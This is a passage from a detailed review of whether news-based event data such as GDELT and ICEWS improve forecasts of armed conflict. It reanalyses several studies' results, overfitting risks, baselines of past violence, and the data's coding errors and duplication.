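| DR Congo | 1.524 | 1.453 | -0.071 |
| Burkina Faso | 6.566 | 6.453 | -0.113 |
| Niger | 3.984 | 3.842 | -0.142 |

Adding GDELT raised the forecast error in 13 countries, lowered it in four and made no difference in 18. On average, it raised the mean squared error by 0.022, or about 1.5%, to about 1.50. A typical error was a factor of 3.40 in deaths (plus one) with GDELT and 3.37 without it, a difference too small for anyone using the forecasts to notice.

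Most of the increase came from Libya, Mozambique and Mali. The average increase in the other 32 countries was only 0.002, but in Mali GDELT raised the error by a non-trivial 12%. The effect had no obvious regional pattern, since GDELT improved forecasts in Niger and Burkina Faso but made them worse in neighbouring Mali.

Removing GDELT improved Attinà and colleagues' forecasts in 13 of 35 countries. They write that it did so "for most countries", which is true only of the 17 where GDELT made any difference. The other 18 may not be a fair test of GDELT. In each of them, the elastic net with GDELT, the elastic net without it and a LASSO had the same error to three decimal places, even in Ethiopia and South Sudan, where the errors were large. Different methods are unlikely to produce identical errors unless they make the same forecasts, so all three probably predicted something like the historical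 average.

The study gives no significance test or confidence interval for the effect of GDELT. In a rough check using the country results, the average increase of 0.022 has a standard error of about 0.014 and a 95% confidence interval from -0.006 to 0.050. The interval includes zero, so the harm could be due to chance. The direction of the changes alone gives slightly stronger evidence of harm. If GDELT were equally likely to help or hurt in each of the 17 countries, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen about 5% of the time. Both calculations treat countries as independent, but neighbours with shared conflicts are not. The agreement between the six horizons adds little evidence, because they cover the same countries and nearly the same deaths.

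So the study is only suggestive evidence that GDELT makes forecasts worse. It is better evidence that GDELT didn't help this model much on average, since the lower end of the interval corresponds to an improvement of only 0.4%. Attinà, Carammia and Iacus have posted their replication material in the GitHub repository *conflicts*, so someone could do a proper test by resampling the months and countries.

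### How extra variables can raise the error

Adding useless variables to a model can make its forecasts worse. Their coefficients should be zero, but researchers have to estimate them from past data, and with few data some estimates will be wrong.

Over 320 independent months, the correlation between the outcome and an unrelated variable has a standard error of about 1/√320, or 0.056. About one unrelated variable in 20 will therefore have a correlation above 0.11 or below -0.11 by chance. If all 100 GDELT series were unrelated to the outcome, about five would have correlations that strong, and the strongest would typically be around 0.15. The problem is worse in practice because each month's news resembles the previous month's. If 320 such months contain only as much information as 80 independent ones, chance correlations will be twice as large.

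A model overfits when it fits chance correlations in past data. These correlations disappear in new data, but their coefficients remain in the model and add error to the forecast. For example, if a variable has a variance of 1, no true effect and no correlation with the other variables, giving it a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected MSE. Two such variables per country would produce nearly all of the average increase that Attinà and colleagues found.

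Even a variable with a real effect can make forecasts worse. Leaving out a variable with a true coefficient of β raises the MSE by β². Including it in an ordinary regression raises the MSE by about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the errors and n is the number of months, because the estimate of β is imprecise. With σ² = 1.5 and n = 320, this increase is 0.0047, so the variable is worth including only if its coefficient is larger than about 0.07. Some genuine early signs of violence may be too weak to improve forecasts.

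The harm was probably small because the elastic net's penalty limits it. Attinà and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, λ, by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the past data and checking it on the rest. But they also required the model to explain at least a set share of the past variation, such as 50% or 75%, and this may have weakened the penalty's protection. Monthly changes in deaths are very hard to predict. If the real signal can explain only 10% of the variation, a model can reach 50% only by using a weaker penalty and fitting coincidences. Adding 100 more series gives it more coincidences to fit.

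Fitting a separate model for each country makes this worse. A single model for 52 countries could have been trained on more than 16,000 country-months, and a pattern that appeared by chance in Mali would have had to hold in other countries too. Separate models are reasonable if the causes of conflict differ between countries, but they leave very little data for judging 753 variables.

The relationship between recorded events and deaths can also change over time, because the amount of news in GDELT grew enormously over the decades and none of the five versions of each series corrects for this. Suppose a model estimates how deaths change when a country's recorded threats rise from 100 to 200 a month. If increased coverage later raises the usual number to 2,000, the same coefficient will produce a very different forecast, even if nothing in the country has changed.

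The other entries gave some support to simpler models. Hegre and colleagues found that models with one or a few variables did at least as well as models with very many, and that several teams did well using only the record of past violence. But in a later summary of the competition, *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can...*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) wrote that complex models with hundreds of parameters are perhaps the best individual tools available. These findings are compatible because a complex model can use its parameters to find patterns in past violence instead of adding more kinds of data.

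### Disputes between states

In *Catching the trigger?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Herlé (2023) reported no gain from event data, even with thousands of cases in a single model. The thesis is about militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

Herlé studied every pair of 187 states in each month from 1995 to 2014, about 4.17 million cases. Only 4,896 were months of dispute, and 833 were onsets. The baseline had 11 structural variables, including whether the two states share a border, how far apart their capitals are, whether they are rivals or allies, and how long they have been at peace with each other. Herlé then added 268 ICEWS variables, each counting one kind of event between the two states in the previous month.

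Because disputes were rare, Herlé kept nearly all the months of dispute and sampled an equal number of peaceful ones, for a total of 9,736 cases. Herlé fitted random forests and XGBoost models on two-thirds of the cases and tested them on the rest. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The models predicted whether two states would be in a dispute, whether a dispute would begin, and how far a dispute would escalate.

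The table compares the best model in each group. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Measure | Structural variables only | With ICEWS counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute under way | F2 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Dispute under way | AUC | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Onset | F2 | 0.254 | 0.132 |
| Onset | Average precision | 0.233 | 0.255 |
| Onset | AUC | 0.678 | 0.784 |
| Level of escalation | F1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

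F1 combines the share of real cases that the model detects with the share of its warnings that are correct. F2 combines the same two shares but gives more weight to the first. Average precision summarises the trade-off between the two across all warning thresholds.

The structural model already predicted ongoing disputes almost perfectly, so event data could hardly have improved it. The event data were still informative on their own. In the sample, 4,297 of the 4,868 pairs in a dispute had at least one recorded event in the month before, compared with only 452 of the 4,868 peaceful pairs. Predicting a dispute whenever ICEWS had recorded any event would have been right 89% of the time. But the structural variables already identified most of these pairs, for example as neighbours or rivals, so the event counts added little.

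The onset results are harder to interpret. Herlé concludes that event counts slightly worsened the forecasts, mainly because F2 fell by almost half. But F2 depends on the warning threshold. At Herlé's threshold, a probability of 0.5, the best model with event counts detected only 30 of the 268 onsets in the test data. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was much higher than that of the structural model. Part of this difference could come from comparing XGBoost with a random forest, but a random forest with event counts also had a higher AUC (0.748) than the structural model. A lower threshold might also have given the model with event counts a better F2.

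This still isn't good evidence that event data help to predict onset. About 45% of the cases without an onset were months in the middle of a dispute, so event counts could have raised the AUC by identifying ongoing disputes rather than by predicting new ones. The model with event counts was also seriously overfitted. It detected about 40% of the onsets in the data used to fit it, but only about 10% in the test data.

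The thesis has other limits, which Herlé mostly acknowledges. Half of the test cases were disputes, but in reality only about one pair-month in 850 was. A model that works well on the balanced sample could therefore raise far too many false alarms in practice. Herlé also relied mainly on one split of the data into training and test cases. If this split was random, months from the same dispute could appear in both sets. The distance between two capitals is almost unique to each pair, so a model could use it to identify pairs that were in a dispute in the training data. That would make the structural variables seem more predictive than they are and leave less room for event data to improve the forecasts.

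### Possible improvements

Both studies tested fairly crude versions of event data, and their authors suggest that better versions might do better.

Attinà and colleagues used all five of their weightings without first testing which worked best. Choosing one version of each series would have cut the number of GDELT variables from 100 to 20 and left fewer chances for overfitting. This seems to me the best defence of the GDELT variables, but it would need to be tested on data that were not used to choose the versions.

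The misordered class scale that their reviewer criticised probably had no effect on accuracy. Each of the 20 event types belongs to a single class, so weighting a type by its class number multiplies its series by a constant. For arrests and other coercion, for instance, the weighted series is four times the plain count. Elastic-net software normally rescales all variables to the same variance, which makes the two series identical. By the same reasoning, at most 60 of the 100 GDELT series contained distinct information.

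Monthly totals may be a more serious problem. A month with ten protests spread evenly has the same total as a month with all ten in the last week, although the second looks more like the start of a crisis. Herlé suggests comparing each month's count with the average of the months before it, which might capture sudden changes better, and correcting for changes in the amount of news that ICEWS covers. Attinà and colleagues suggest fitting their model to a moving window of recent months. A later forecasting system, *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025), combines rolling windows with an elastic net that selects the variables.

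The competition also barely tested GDELT's main practical advantages. GDELT publishes its data within a day, but the teams had to forecast October 2020 from data that ended in August, because newer UCDP figures weren't available. The elastic net produced no forecasts for 17 countries, many of which had little or no history of conflict. Hand-coded records of past deaths can't signal a first outbreak of violence in one of those countries, so news reports might be most useful there.

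Hegre and colleagues still think that an improved forecasting model should include event data, along with topics extracted from news articles and data on internet searches. They were judging which ideas from the competition to combine, and didn't test such a model. The other entry with event data, which used ICEWS, had mixed results, depending on the score. Attinà and colleagues defend GDELT because they consider a small loss of accuracy acceptable if event data make the forecasts easier to interpret.

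## What event data are compared with, and what is being forecast

Studies that disagree about event data have often tested different things. Blair and Sambanis forecast the onset of civil war and compared event data with structural variables. Attinà and colleagues forecast changes in the number of deaths, and their baseline included recent deaths. Event data could help with the first task but not the second, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

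### Adding events to a model of grievances

Chiba and Gleditsch wanted to test event data against a stronger baseline than earlier studies had used, because almost any addition looks useful when the baseline is weak. They objected that Chadefaux had compared newspaper signals with a model based on military capabilities and regime type, which do little to explain why people would rebel.

Chiba and Gleditsch took their baseline from an earlier study by Gleditsch, Halvard Buhaug and Lars-Erik Cederman, whose model measured inequality between ethnic groups as well as between individuals. That model had identified 8 of the 26 civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009, while a model with only inequality between individuals had identified 4. Chiba and Gleditsch rebuilt it with monthly data from 1996 to 2012. The rebuilt model included population, income, democracy, the size of the largest group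 facing discrimination, and whether a group had recently lost power. Its only measure of past conflict was the number of months since the last war.

They then added ICEWS counts from earlier months of what the government did to civilians, the opposition and rebels, and what the opposition and rebels did to the government. They left out acts by civilians against the government, which are less often organised. They also modelled wars over territory, such as separatist wars, separately from wars over control of the government, which often grow out of coups or protest movements.

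They tested the models by splitting the data at random into four parts, fitting each model to three and scoring it on the fourth, and they repeated this ten times. These are the AUCs from those tests, with the numbers of cases calculated from the reported percentages of correct predictions.

| Forecast | Cases, 1996–2012 | Grievance model | With events added | Events only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial onset | 74 | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.693 |
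| Governmental onset | 73 | 0.819 | 0.863 | 0.660 |
| Territorial termination | 41 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.631 |
| Governmental termination | 57 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.651 |

Adding events raised the AUC in all four rows, but only the gain for governmental onset, 0.044, is sizeable. Chiba and Gleditsch give no confidence intervals. With about 70 onsets, an AUC of 0.82 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The difference in AUC between the two models has a smaller standard error because they rank many countries alike, so the gain for governmental onset may well be real. The other three gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

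Adding event data raised the AUC but hardly changed the number of wars the models detected. In the data used to fit the models, at a warning threshold of 1% a month, the governmental model detected 26 of 73 onsets without event data and 26 of 72 with material conflict events added. For territorial onset, the number detected rose from 41 to 43 of 74. In the governmental model, the events must have improved the ranking elsewhere, for example by lowering the estimated risk for countries that stayed at peace.

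The events-only model did badly, and Chiba and Gleditsch give an example of why. It gave Australia a fairly high risk of civil war because the country had many conflict events in 2005. These came from the Cronulla riots, in which surfers and young men of Middle Eastern origin fought at a Sydney beach and the police moved in. A count of clashes isn't enough to tell a riot like this from the start of a rebellion. The grievance model can help because it includes whether a large group is shut out of power.

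Their expectations about which events would matter were only partly right. Material conflict was the best predictor of governmental onset, and hostile acts by dissidents were the most informative kind, as they had expected. But verbal conflict predicted territorial onset as well as material conflict did. Cooperation helped to predict the end of territorial wars, but government concessions turned out to be no more informative than rebel ones.

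### The 2013–2014 forecast

The random splits mixed earlier and later years. In a stricter test, Chiba and Gleditsch fitted the models to data up to 2012 and forecast 2013 and 2014. They combined each country's monthly risks into one risk for the whole period:

risk over 24 months = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₄)

A constant monthly risk of 0.5%, for example, becomes a two-year risk of about 11%.

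Adding event data now improved forecasts of territorial onset, raising the AUC from 0.905 to 0.932, but worsened forecasts of governmental onset, lowering the AUC from 0.884 to 0.868. This is close to the opposite of the cross-validation result, in which almost all the benefit was for governmental onset.

These results are based on very few wars. The article doesn't give the number of onsets, but the Brier scores allow a rough estimate. When most forecasts are close to zero, each onset adds nearly 1 to the sum of squared errors and each peaceful country adds almost nothing, so the Brier score is close to the share of countries with an onset. The scores were about 0.04, which suggests about seven onsets of each kind among roughly 170 countries. If there were seven, one of those countries falling 18 places in the ranking would account for the whole drop in the AUC for governmental onset, and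 one rising about 30 places would account for the gain for territorial onset.

The Brier score for governmental onset actually improved when they added events, from 0.041 to 0.038, while the AUC got worse.

The forecasts of war termination are based on three territorial and three governmental cases. The model using only event data had an AUC of 0.939 for the end of territorial wars, compared with 0.515 for the grievance model. In cross-validation, the events-only model had been the worst of the three at this task. I wouldn't draw conclusions from either AUC.

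The test also barely measures timing. It combines 24 monthly risks into one number, so a model gets the same score whether it raised a country's risk just before the war or a year too early. A forecast for 2015 shows more of what event data can do. The risk for Mozambique rose because the government took more hostile action against its opponents from April onwards, in a country that normally has few recorded events. But the forecast used event data up to December 2015, so nobody could have made it in January 2015.

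### Where the grievance model fits badly

Chiba and Gleditsch conclude that events help most where the structural model fits worst. One reason to expect this is that there is little to improve in a model that already ranks most cases correctly. Another is that researchers developed the idea of inequality between groups mainly to explain territorial conflict, so it probably misses more of what leads to a coup or a fight over the government.

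In the data used to fit the models, events always added more to the AUC when the grievance model's own AUC was lower, from 0.008 for territorial onset (0.882 without events) to 0.099 for governmental termination (0.761 without events). In cross-validation, most of this pattern disappears. The worst grievance model, for governmental termination, gained 0.023, about half as much as the much better model for governmental onset. In 2013–2014, events helped the better of the two onset models and hurt the worse one.

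Some of the original pattern was therefore probably overfitting, but the conclusion is still plausible. If event data mostly make up for what is missing from the baseline, they should add less as the baseline improves. The most obvious thing missing from the grievance model is recent violence. The model includes the number of months since the last war, but it can't distinguish a country where twenty people died in clashes last month from one where nobody did.

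### Past violence as a baseline

Researchers have known for some time that forecasts based on past conflict are hard to improve on. In *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), the political scientists Skyler Cranmer and Bruce Desmarais forecast conflict between states. Their best model used only the pattern of earlier conflicts, and adding other variables usually made its predictions worse, which they took as a sign of overfitting. Even the best model was not very accurate. They suggested that either conflict is so noisy that nobody could do much better with existing data, or existing theories are missing a major cause.

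Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, make the strongest case for relying on past violence. They used UCDP GED data to forecast monthly deaths one month ahead in about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024. One random forest used only the country's deaths in each of the previous six months and its total over the previous year. Another added income, population, regime type and ethnic diversity. A third left out the monthly deaths. They refitted the models every year on the data available by then.

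In nearly all cases, the model that used only past deaths did as well as or better than the model with the extra variables. The reported results were similar for forecasts three and six months ahead.

Their explanation is that violence feeds on itself. An attack provokes retaliation, and retaliation provokes another attack. Armed groups also need time to regroup, resupply and plan, so fighting comes in bursts with lulls between them. They illustrate the consequence with a simple model:

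yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the level of violence in month t, ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much violence carries over from one month to the next, and εₜ is a random shock. If ρ is 0.8, last month's violence explains 0.8² = 64% of the variation in this month's. A structural variable that tracks only the country's average level of violence explains none of the variation around that average, even if it is why the average is high.

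Results from DynAttn, a forecasting system by Iacus and colleagues, support the same conclusion for forecasts one to twelve months ahead. The system multiplies each predictor by a learned number called a gate, and a penalty pushes the gates of unhelpful predictors towards zero. In the border region of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, deaths in state-based conflict six months earlier had a gate of 0.50 and population had a gate of 0.001. Recent violence and violence in neighbouring areas mattered in all four regions they studied. In the Sahel and the Horn of Africa, drought and rainfall mattered about as much as violence did. Structural variables generally had small gates, although agricultural output had a gate of 0.36 in the Congo region, higher than most measures of past violence.

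Iacus and colleagues describe DynAttn's predictors for past violence, climate, population, the economy, land use and distance, and name none from GDELT or any other news source, so DynAttn doesn't test event data. Two of its authors had earlier found that GDELT made their forecasts slightly worse, but the DynAttn dataset came from a Canadian government forecasting competition, so the absence of news isn't a judgement on its value. Chadefaux and Schincariol didn't test event data either, though they mention "real-time political event data" as a finer-grained alternative to their variables. Both studies show the accuracy that forecasts using event data have to beat, but not whether such forecasts can beat it.

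Baselines built on past violence also vary widely in quality. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) compared their forecasts for small areas of Africa and the Middle East with several simple rules. They scored both with the CRPS, which extends absolute error to forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes (lower is better). In 2018, their main model scored 0.130, compared with 0.144 for always forecasting zero, 0.192 for treating the death tolls from the previous twelve months as equally likely outcomes, and 0.386 for centring the forecast on the last known death toll.

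In 2023, the rule based on the last known number scored 9.75, compared with 0.215 for the model, probably because the data ended in October 2022, during very heavy fighting in Ethiopia that stopped the following month. A study could therefore make event data look very useful by comparing them with the wrong record of past violence. The best simple rule was much harder to beat. The main model, which used a large set of predictors but also no news, improved on it by 0.3% to 10%, depending on the year.

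In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman and colleagues found that detailed histories separating different kinds of violence gave the best forecasts in Colombia and Indonesia. Rich social and economic data were a good substitute for these histories. A baseline that contains only total deaths may therefore be too weak, and part of any gain from event data could come from distinctions between kinds of violence that UCDP GED or ACLED already make.

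### When event counts repeat the record of violence

Chadefaux and Schincariol's argument against structural variables doesn't apply directly to event data, because event counts can change as quickly as violence does. A different problem is that many event data record violence already in the baseline.

Suppose that this month's deaths have a correlation of 0.8 with next month's. GDELT's count of fighting has a correlation of 0.9 with this month's deaths, and the rest of it is noise. Its correlation with next month's deaths is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so on its own it explains 0.72² = 52% of the variation. Compared with structural variables that barely change, this is an excellent predictor. But this month's deaths explain 64% by themselves. The share that two predictors explain together is

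R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. With 0.8, 0.72 and 0.9, R² is exactly 64%, so the GDELT count adds nothing. If GDELT also contained some early warning, and its correlation with next month's deaths were 0.75, R² would rise only to 64.5%. With a limited amount of data, the cost of estimating another coefficient could easily outweigh this gain.

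GDELT adds more to a forecast when the hand-coded data arrive late. At the end of March, a forecaster might have UCDP figures only up to February but GDELT counts up to March. February's deaths alone explain 41% of the variation in April's, and adding GDELT's March count raises this to 55%. The improvement comes from GDELT covering a month that is missing from the baseline, not from any change in its accuracy.

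Chadefaux and Schincariol used the true number of deaths up to the month before each forecast. This is normal practice in research, but a forecaster would not have had all of those figures in time. Testing event data in the same way would miss one of the main practical reasons for using them, which is that they are available sooner than death counts.

### Onset, continuing conflict and the horizon

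A model that uses only past deaths can't predict a first outbreak, because it has to give a country on the edge of civil war the same forecast as Denmark if neither has any recorded deaths. Chadefaux and Schincariol included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, and they warn that their result may not hold for onset in peaceful countries.

DynAttn has a similar gap. For a large group of countries, all its gates were close to zero, so none of its predictors was much use there. The model still had an R² of 0.955 one month ahead and 0.897 twelve months ahead. But Iacus and colleagues calculated R² from raw death counts. In the test year, 114 of the 191 countries had no deaths, while Ukraine had 57,166 and five others had more than 10,000 each. A model that predicted these wars well could miss every small new conflict and still get nearly the same R².

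The highest AUC for a model with event data has the same limitation. *When the Levee Breaks* (Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari 2022) combined structural variables with trends in event data to forecast which countries would have an armed conflict in a given year. Its best model had an AUC of 0.978 without using the previous year's outcome and a higher AUC with it, which suggests that many of the conflicts it had to predict were already under way. For unarmed uprisings, the AUC was 0.829.

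Event data have the most room to help in forecasting onset in countries without recent violence. According to *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, the topics of news articles seem to help forecast such onsets. However, the evidence is also thinnest for these cases, because there are so few onsets to test on.

The horizon also matters, because information about the current situation loses value with time, whether it comes from UCDP or GDELT. In the simple model with ρ = 0.8, this month's violence explains 64% of the variation one month ahead, 26% three months ahead and 7% six months ahead. Real wars seem to persist more than this, since Chadefaux and Schincariol found similar results at all three horizons. Chiba and Gleditsch expected events to give only short notice, so they used months instead of years. Over several years, differences in income and political exclusion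 should matter more.

So if event data are useful, it should be mainly for onsets a few months ahead. The studies that measured what event data add to a baseline fit this idea loosely:

| Study | Forecast | Baseline | Effect of adding event data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiba and Gleditsch | Start or end of a civil war | Grievances, income, months of peace | AUC up by 0.001 to 0.044 in cross-validation |
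| Herlé | Start of a dispute between two states | Borders, rivalry, alliances, length of peace | AUC up by 0.106, F2 down by 0.122 |
| Attinà and colleagues | Change in deaths | 653 variables, including recent deaths | MSE up by about 1.5% seven months ahead |

Event data improved forecasts in studies of onset whose baselines had little information on recent violence, and worsened them in a study of deaths whose baseline had a lot. But the studies also differ in how many predictors they added and how much data they had. Chiba and Gleditsch's main model added two ICEWS counts, whose effects could change over time, and was fitted to more than 33,000 country-months. Attinà and colleagues added 100 GDELT series to models with about 320 months of data each. Overfitting alone could have produced the difference in results.

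None of these studies uses the same event data and method with both baselines and both targets, which would be necessary to separate these explanations. The most useful missing test is whether event data improve forecasts of onset when the baseline includes recent low-level violence and protests from UCDP GED and ACLED.

### Forecasting GDELT with GDELT

Some studies that report large improvements in forecasting "conflict" are forecasting GDELT's own event counts. Huang and Hampton (2025), in *Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer*, forecast weekly GDELT counts of 20 CAMEO event types in each of 97 provinces of Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Israel, a total of 1,940 series. They combined a neural network with a second model that corrects its errors in bursts of activity, and reduced the average error over the next ten weeks from 106.0 to 21.8. Their model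 won an earlier competition, organised by two US government agencies, that set the same kind of task.

The study provides evidence about how to forecast GDELT counts. It doesn't show that GDELT predicts violence, because it has no independent measure of violence such as UCDP GED or ACLED. It also can't show what GDELT adds to other data, because the neural network used for comparison also relied on GDELT.

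GDELT event counts can be predictable even if violence isn't. Suppose a province has about ten attacks a week, and nobody can predict whether next week will have more or fewer. Each attack normally produces 3 rows in GDELT, but then foreign reporters arrive and stay for several months, and each attack produces 30. A forecaster can now use last week's count to predict whether next week's will be about 30 or about 300. This forecast of the count will be very good, but it won't help predict whether attacks will increase.

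Huang and Hampton also don't compare their model with a forecast of zero or of last week's count. A forecast of zero would be hard to beat in most weeks, since 93% of the weekly counts were zero and about half of the rest were 3 or less.

Using GDELT to forecast deaths in UCDP GED or ACLED avoids most of this circularity, but not all of it. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that hand-coded conflict data also depend mostly on news reports, and reporters cover some places much better than others. A place with more reporters will tend to have both more rows in GDELT and more recorded deaths, so the two can be correlated partly because they share sources.

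## How accurate GDELT is, and how it compares with ICEWS, ACLED and UCDP

GDELT may do poorly in forecasts because many of its records are wrong. If so, better-coded event data should do better in the same models, and the weak results so far would be poor evidence about whether the news contains early warnings. Researchers have checked GDELT by reading the articles behind its records and by comparing its counts with other datasets.

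### How records go wrong

The most common error is recording one event many times. After Boko Haram abducted schoolgirls from Chibok in 2014, the news site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to chart kidnappings in Nigeria and reported a steep rise. Much of the rise came from coverage of Chibok, which had produced hundreds of extra "kidnappings", and the site apologised. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) explained in *Science* that the designers of GDELT and ICEWS didn't set out to remove duplicates, and that some users have treated repeated records as a sign that an event was important.

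Adding news sources can make duplication worse, because software may turn ten accounts of one battle into ten records, each with its own mistakes. A person who reads all ten accounts can combine them into one better record.

GDELT also puts events in the wrong place. When an article gives no location more precise than "Nigeria", GDELT places the event at the centre of the country. As a result, FiveThirtyEight found an unusually high rate of kidnapping in the Federal Capital Territory, which lies near the centre. Names cause other mistakes. Halkia, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Global Conflict Risk Index*, found records located in Jordan and Chad that came from articles about people called Jordan or Chad, or by authors with those names, mostly in the United States. ICEWS makes similar mistakes. In 2018 it recorded an abduction or hijacking involving Air Zimbabwe in a place called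 Chikore, but there had been no hijacking, and the news was about Simba Chikore, the airline's former chief operating officer.

The software can also record old events as new ones, because it codes one sentence at a time and misses the context. If an article in 2027 mentions the Kano arrests of March 2026 as background, in a sentence that gives no date, the software could record a second round of arrests in 2027.

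Some records describe events that never happened. In June 2019 ICEWS recorded 25 clashes in Washington between the US government and Iran, all coded as fighting with artillery and tanks, but the articles described a verbal dispute. GDELT classified a warning about high winds in the United States as an attack with aerial weapons.

Growth in news coverage is a separate problem, because it can raise event counts even when every record is correct. Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013) shows that the number of events in ICEWS stayed fairly stable as its source articles increased, whereas GDELT's events grew exponentially along with its articles. Wang and colleagues add that ICEWS kept roughly the same sources for nearly 25 years. GDELT has added sources without fully documenting when and how, so users can't easily tell whether a jump in its counts reflects events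 or new sources.

### How common the errors are

The most discouraging check of GDELT comes from Halkia and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who were considering it for a conflict warning system. They took records of the three most violent CAMEO event types (assault, fighting and mass violence) in eight countries, including Bangladesh, Botswana and Colombia, and read the article behind each record. They added the Marshall Islands as a control because they expected no such violence there.

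| Group | Records | Share of all records | Share after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 5,990 | 69.8% | |
| Irrelevant | 1,865 | 21.7% | 71.9% |
| Unreliable source or dead link | 327 | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Possibly usable | 288 | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Usable | 114 | 1.3% | 4.4% |

(These groups add up to 8,584 records, slightly fewer than the total of 8,668 that Halkia and colleagues give.)

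A record counted as usable if its article reported a violent event in the right country and month. Most "possibly usable" records described an event that happened somewhere else or at another time, or one whose relevance was debatable. Of the 114 usable records, 54% had the wrong event code, which leaves about 50 that were both relevant and correctly coded. None of the 681 records for Jordan in January 2019 was usable, nor was any of the 12 for the Marshall Islands.

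A smaller check was much more favourable. The GDELT Project's *Predicting Violence in Sudan for Humanitarian Relief* describes a 2014 conference paper that compared 50 randomly chosen records from Sudan and South Sudan with their source articles. The paper found that 79% of the records had the right first actor, 78.5% the right second actor, 75.4% the right location and 81.2% the right event code.

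These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two checks were different. The reviewers of the Sudan records checked whether each record matched its article, so a duplicate could count as correct. Halkia and colleagues asked whether a record would help someone count violence in a particular country and month. The Sudan figures are also less reassuring when combined. If errors in the four fields were independent, only 38% of the records (0.79 × 0.785 × 0.754 × 0.812) would be right in all four. With 50 records, each percentage also has a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points.

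In a larger check, Wang and colleagues collected 431,549 GDELT protest records up to July 2014, of which 344,481 had a working link to the article. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 records that looked likely to describe a protest at the time of the report. A machine-learning classifier labeled only 49.5% of these as describing actual protests, close to the share people found when they read 1,000 records.

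Their best-known figure is that only 21% of GDELT's valid links lead to a true protest. (Their other figures imply about 16%, since 49.5% of the 113,932 links left after filtering is roughly 56,400, out of 344,481 valid links, so the 21% must have a different basis.) For ICEWS they give about 80%, but only for records that had already passed a keyword filter. The most comparable GDELT figure is the 49.5%, which also comes after filtering. Fewer than 20% of the ICEWS records were duplicates.

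ICEWS still does clearly better. The 80% is also close to the 75% or so in a separate validation described by Predictive Heuristics, which measured how often trained human coders agreed with the events ICEWS had identified.

Users can remove some of these errors. Halkia and colleagues suggest deleting records with near-identical articles and ignoring code 190, for unspecified use of military force, because it was often wrong. Better software can help too. According to Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers*, a newer coding program recorded about half as many material conflict events as an older one for most pairs of actors, presumably because it produced fewer false positives.

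### Agreement between datasets

Checking articles can't reveal which events a dataset missed. For that, researchers have to compare it with other records of the same period.

In an early study from 2013, Ward, Beger and colleagues compared GDELT and ICEWS on protests in Egypt and Turkey in 2011 and 2012 and on fighting in Syria over the same period. Both datasets picked up major events very well, but GDELT greatly overstated the number of events and ICEWS missed some. Ward's summary for Predictive Heuristics notes that nobody had a good record of what had really happened, so the comparison couldn't show exactly how wrong each dataset was.

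Wang and colleagues came closer to such a record. For Latin America they used the Gold Standard Report, a list of protests that human coders at the non-profit MITRE Corporation compiled from local and international news. They also used SPEED, a global dataset built by human coders working with software.

| Comparison of protest records | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GDELT and the Gold Standard Report | Correlation of 0.222 |
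| ICEWS and the Gold Standard Report | Correlation of 0.229 |
| GDELT and ICEWS | Correlation of 0.317 |
| GDELT and SPEED | Both recorded a protest on the same day in 17.2% of cases |
| ICEWS and SPEED | Both recorded a protest on the same day in 10.3% of cases |

These correlations are very low for datasets that are supposed to measure the same thing. They also cast some doubt on the idea that GDELT's main problem is faulty coding, since ICEWS had far fewer false protests but its counts followed the hand-coded list no better. One plausible reason is that ICEWS gains accuracy partly by recording fewer events, and so misses more real protests, which can harm a forecast as much as including false ones.

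Agreement was better when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014, and in countries that the Western press covers more, such as Brazil. It also improved when Wang and colleagues compared weekly or monthly counts instead of daily ones. That matters because most forecasting models use monthly counts.

Two datasets whose daily counts are weakly correlated could still have strongly correlated monthly averages. Suppose the true level of protest is constant within each month and varies between months with a variance of 1. Two datasets measure it every day, each with independent random errors with a variance of 3.5. The correlation between their daily counts is 1/(1 + 3.5), or 0.22, about the same as Wang and colleagues found. Averaging over 30 days reduces the variance of the errors to 3.5/30, or about 0.12, and raises the correlation to 0.90.

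Real datasets won't improve this much, because their errors aren't independent. Coverage of Chibok lasted for weeks, and averaging over a month doesn't remove an error that lasts all month. Schrodt compared weekly counts from ICEWS and a dataset built from BBC reports and found correlations of about 0.45, which he considered surprisingly high given how different the two datasets were.

Local violence is harder to measure than national totals. In *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence*, Hammond and Weidmann (2014) compared GDELT with two hand-coded datasets. They called the overall correlation "mediocre", found serious geographic bias at the local level, and advised researchers who study local conflict to wait for a better way of locating events. Predictive Heuristics had praised GDELT's locations a year earlier, but Halkia and colleagues later found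 its coordinates so unreliable that they recommended ignoring them. The locations are probably not good enough for small areas. They are probably good enough for many national counts, except in countries whose names have other meanings, such as Jordan.

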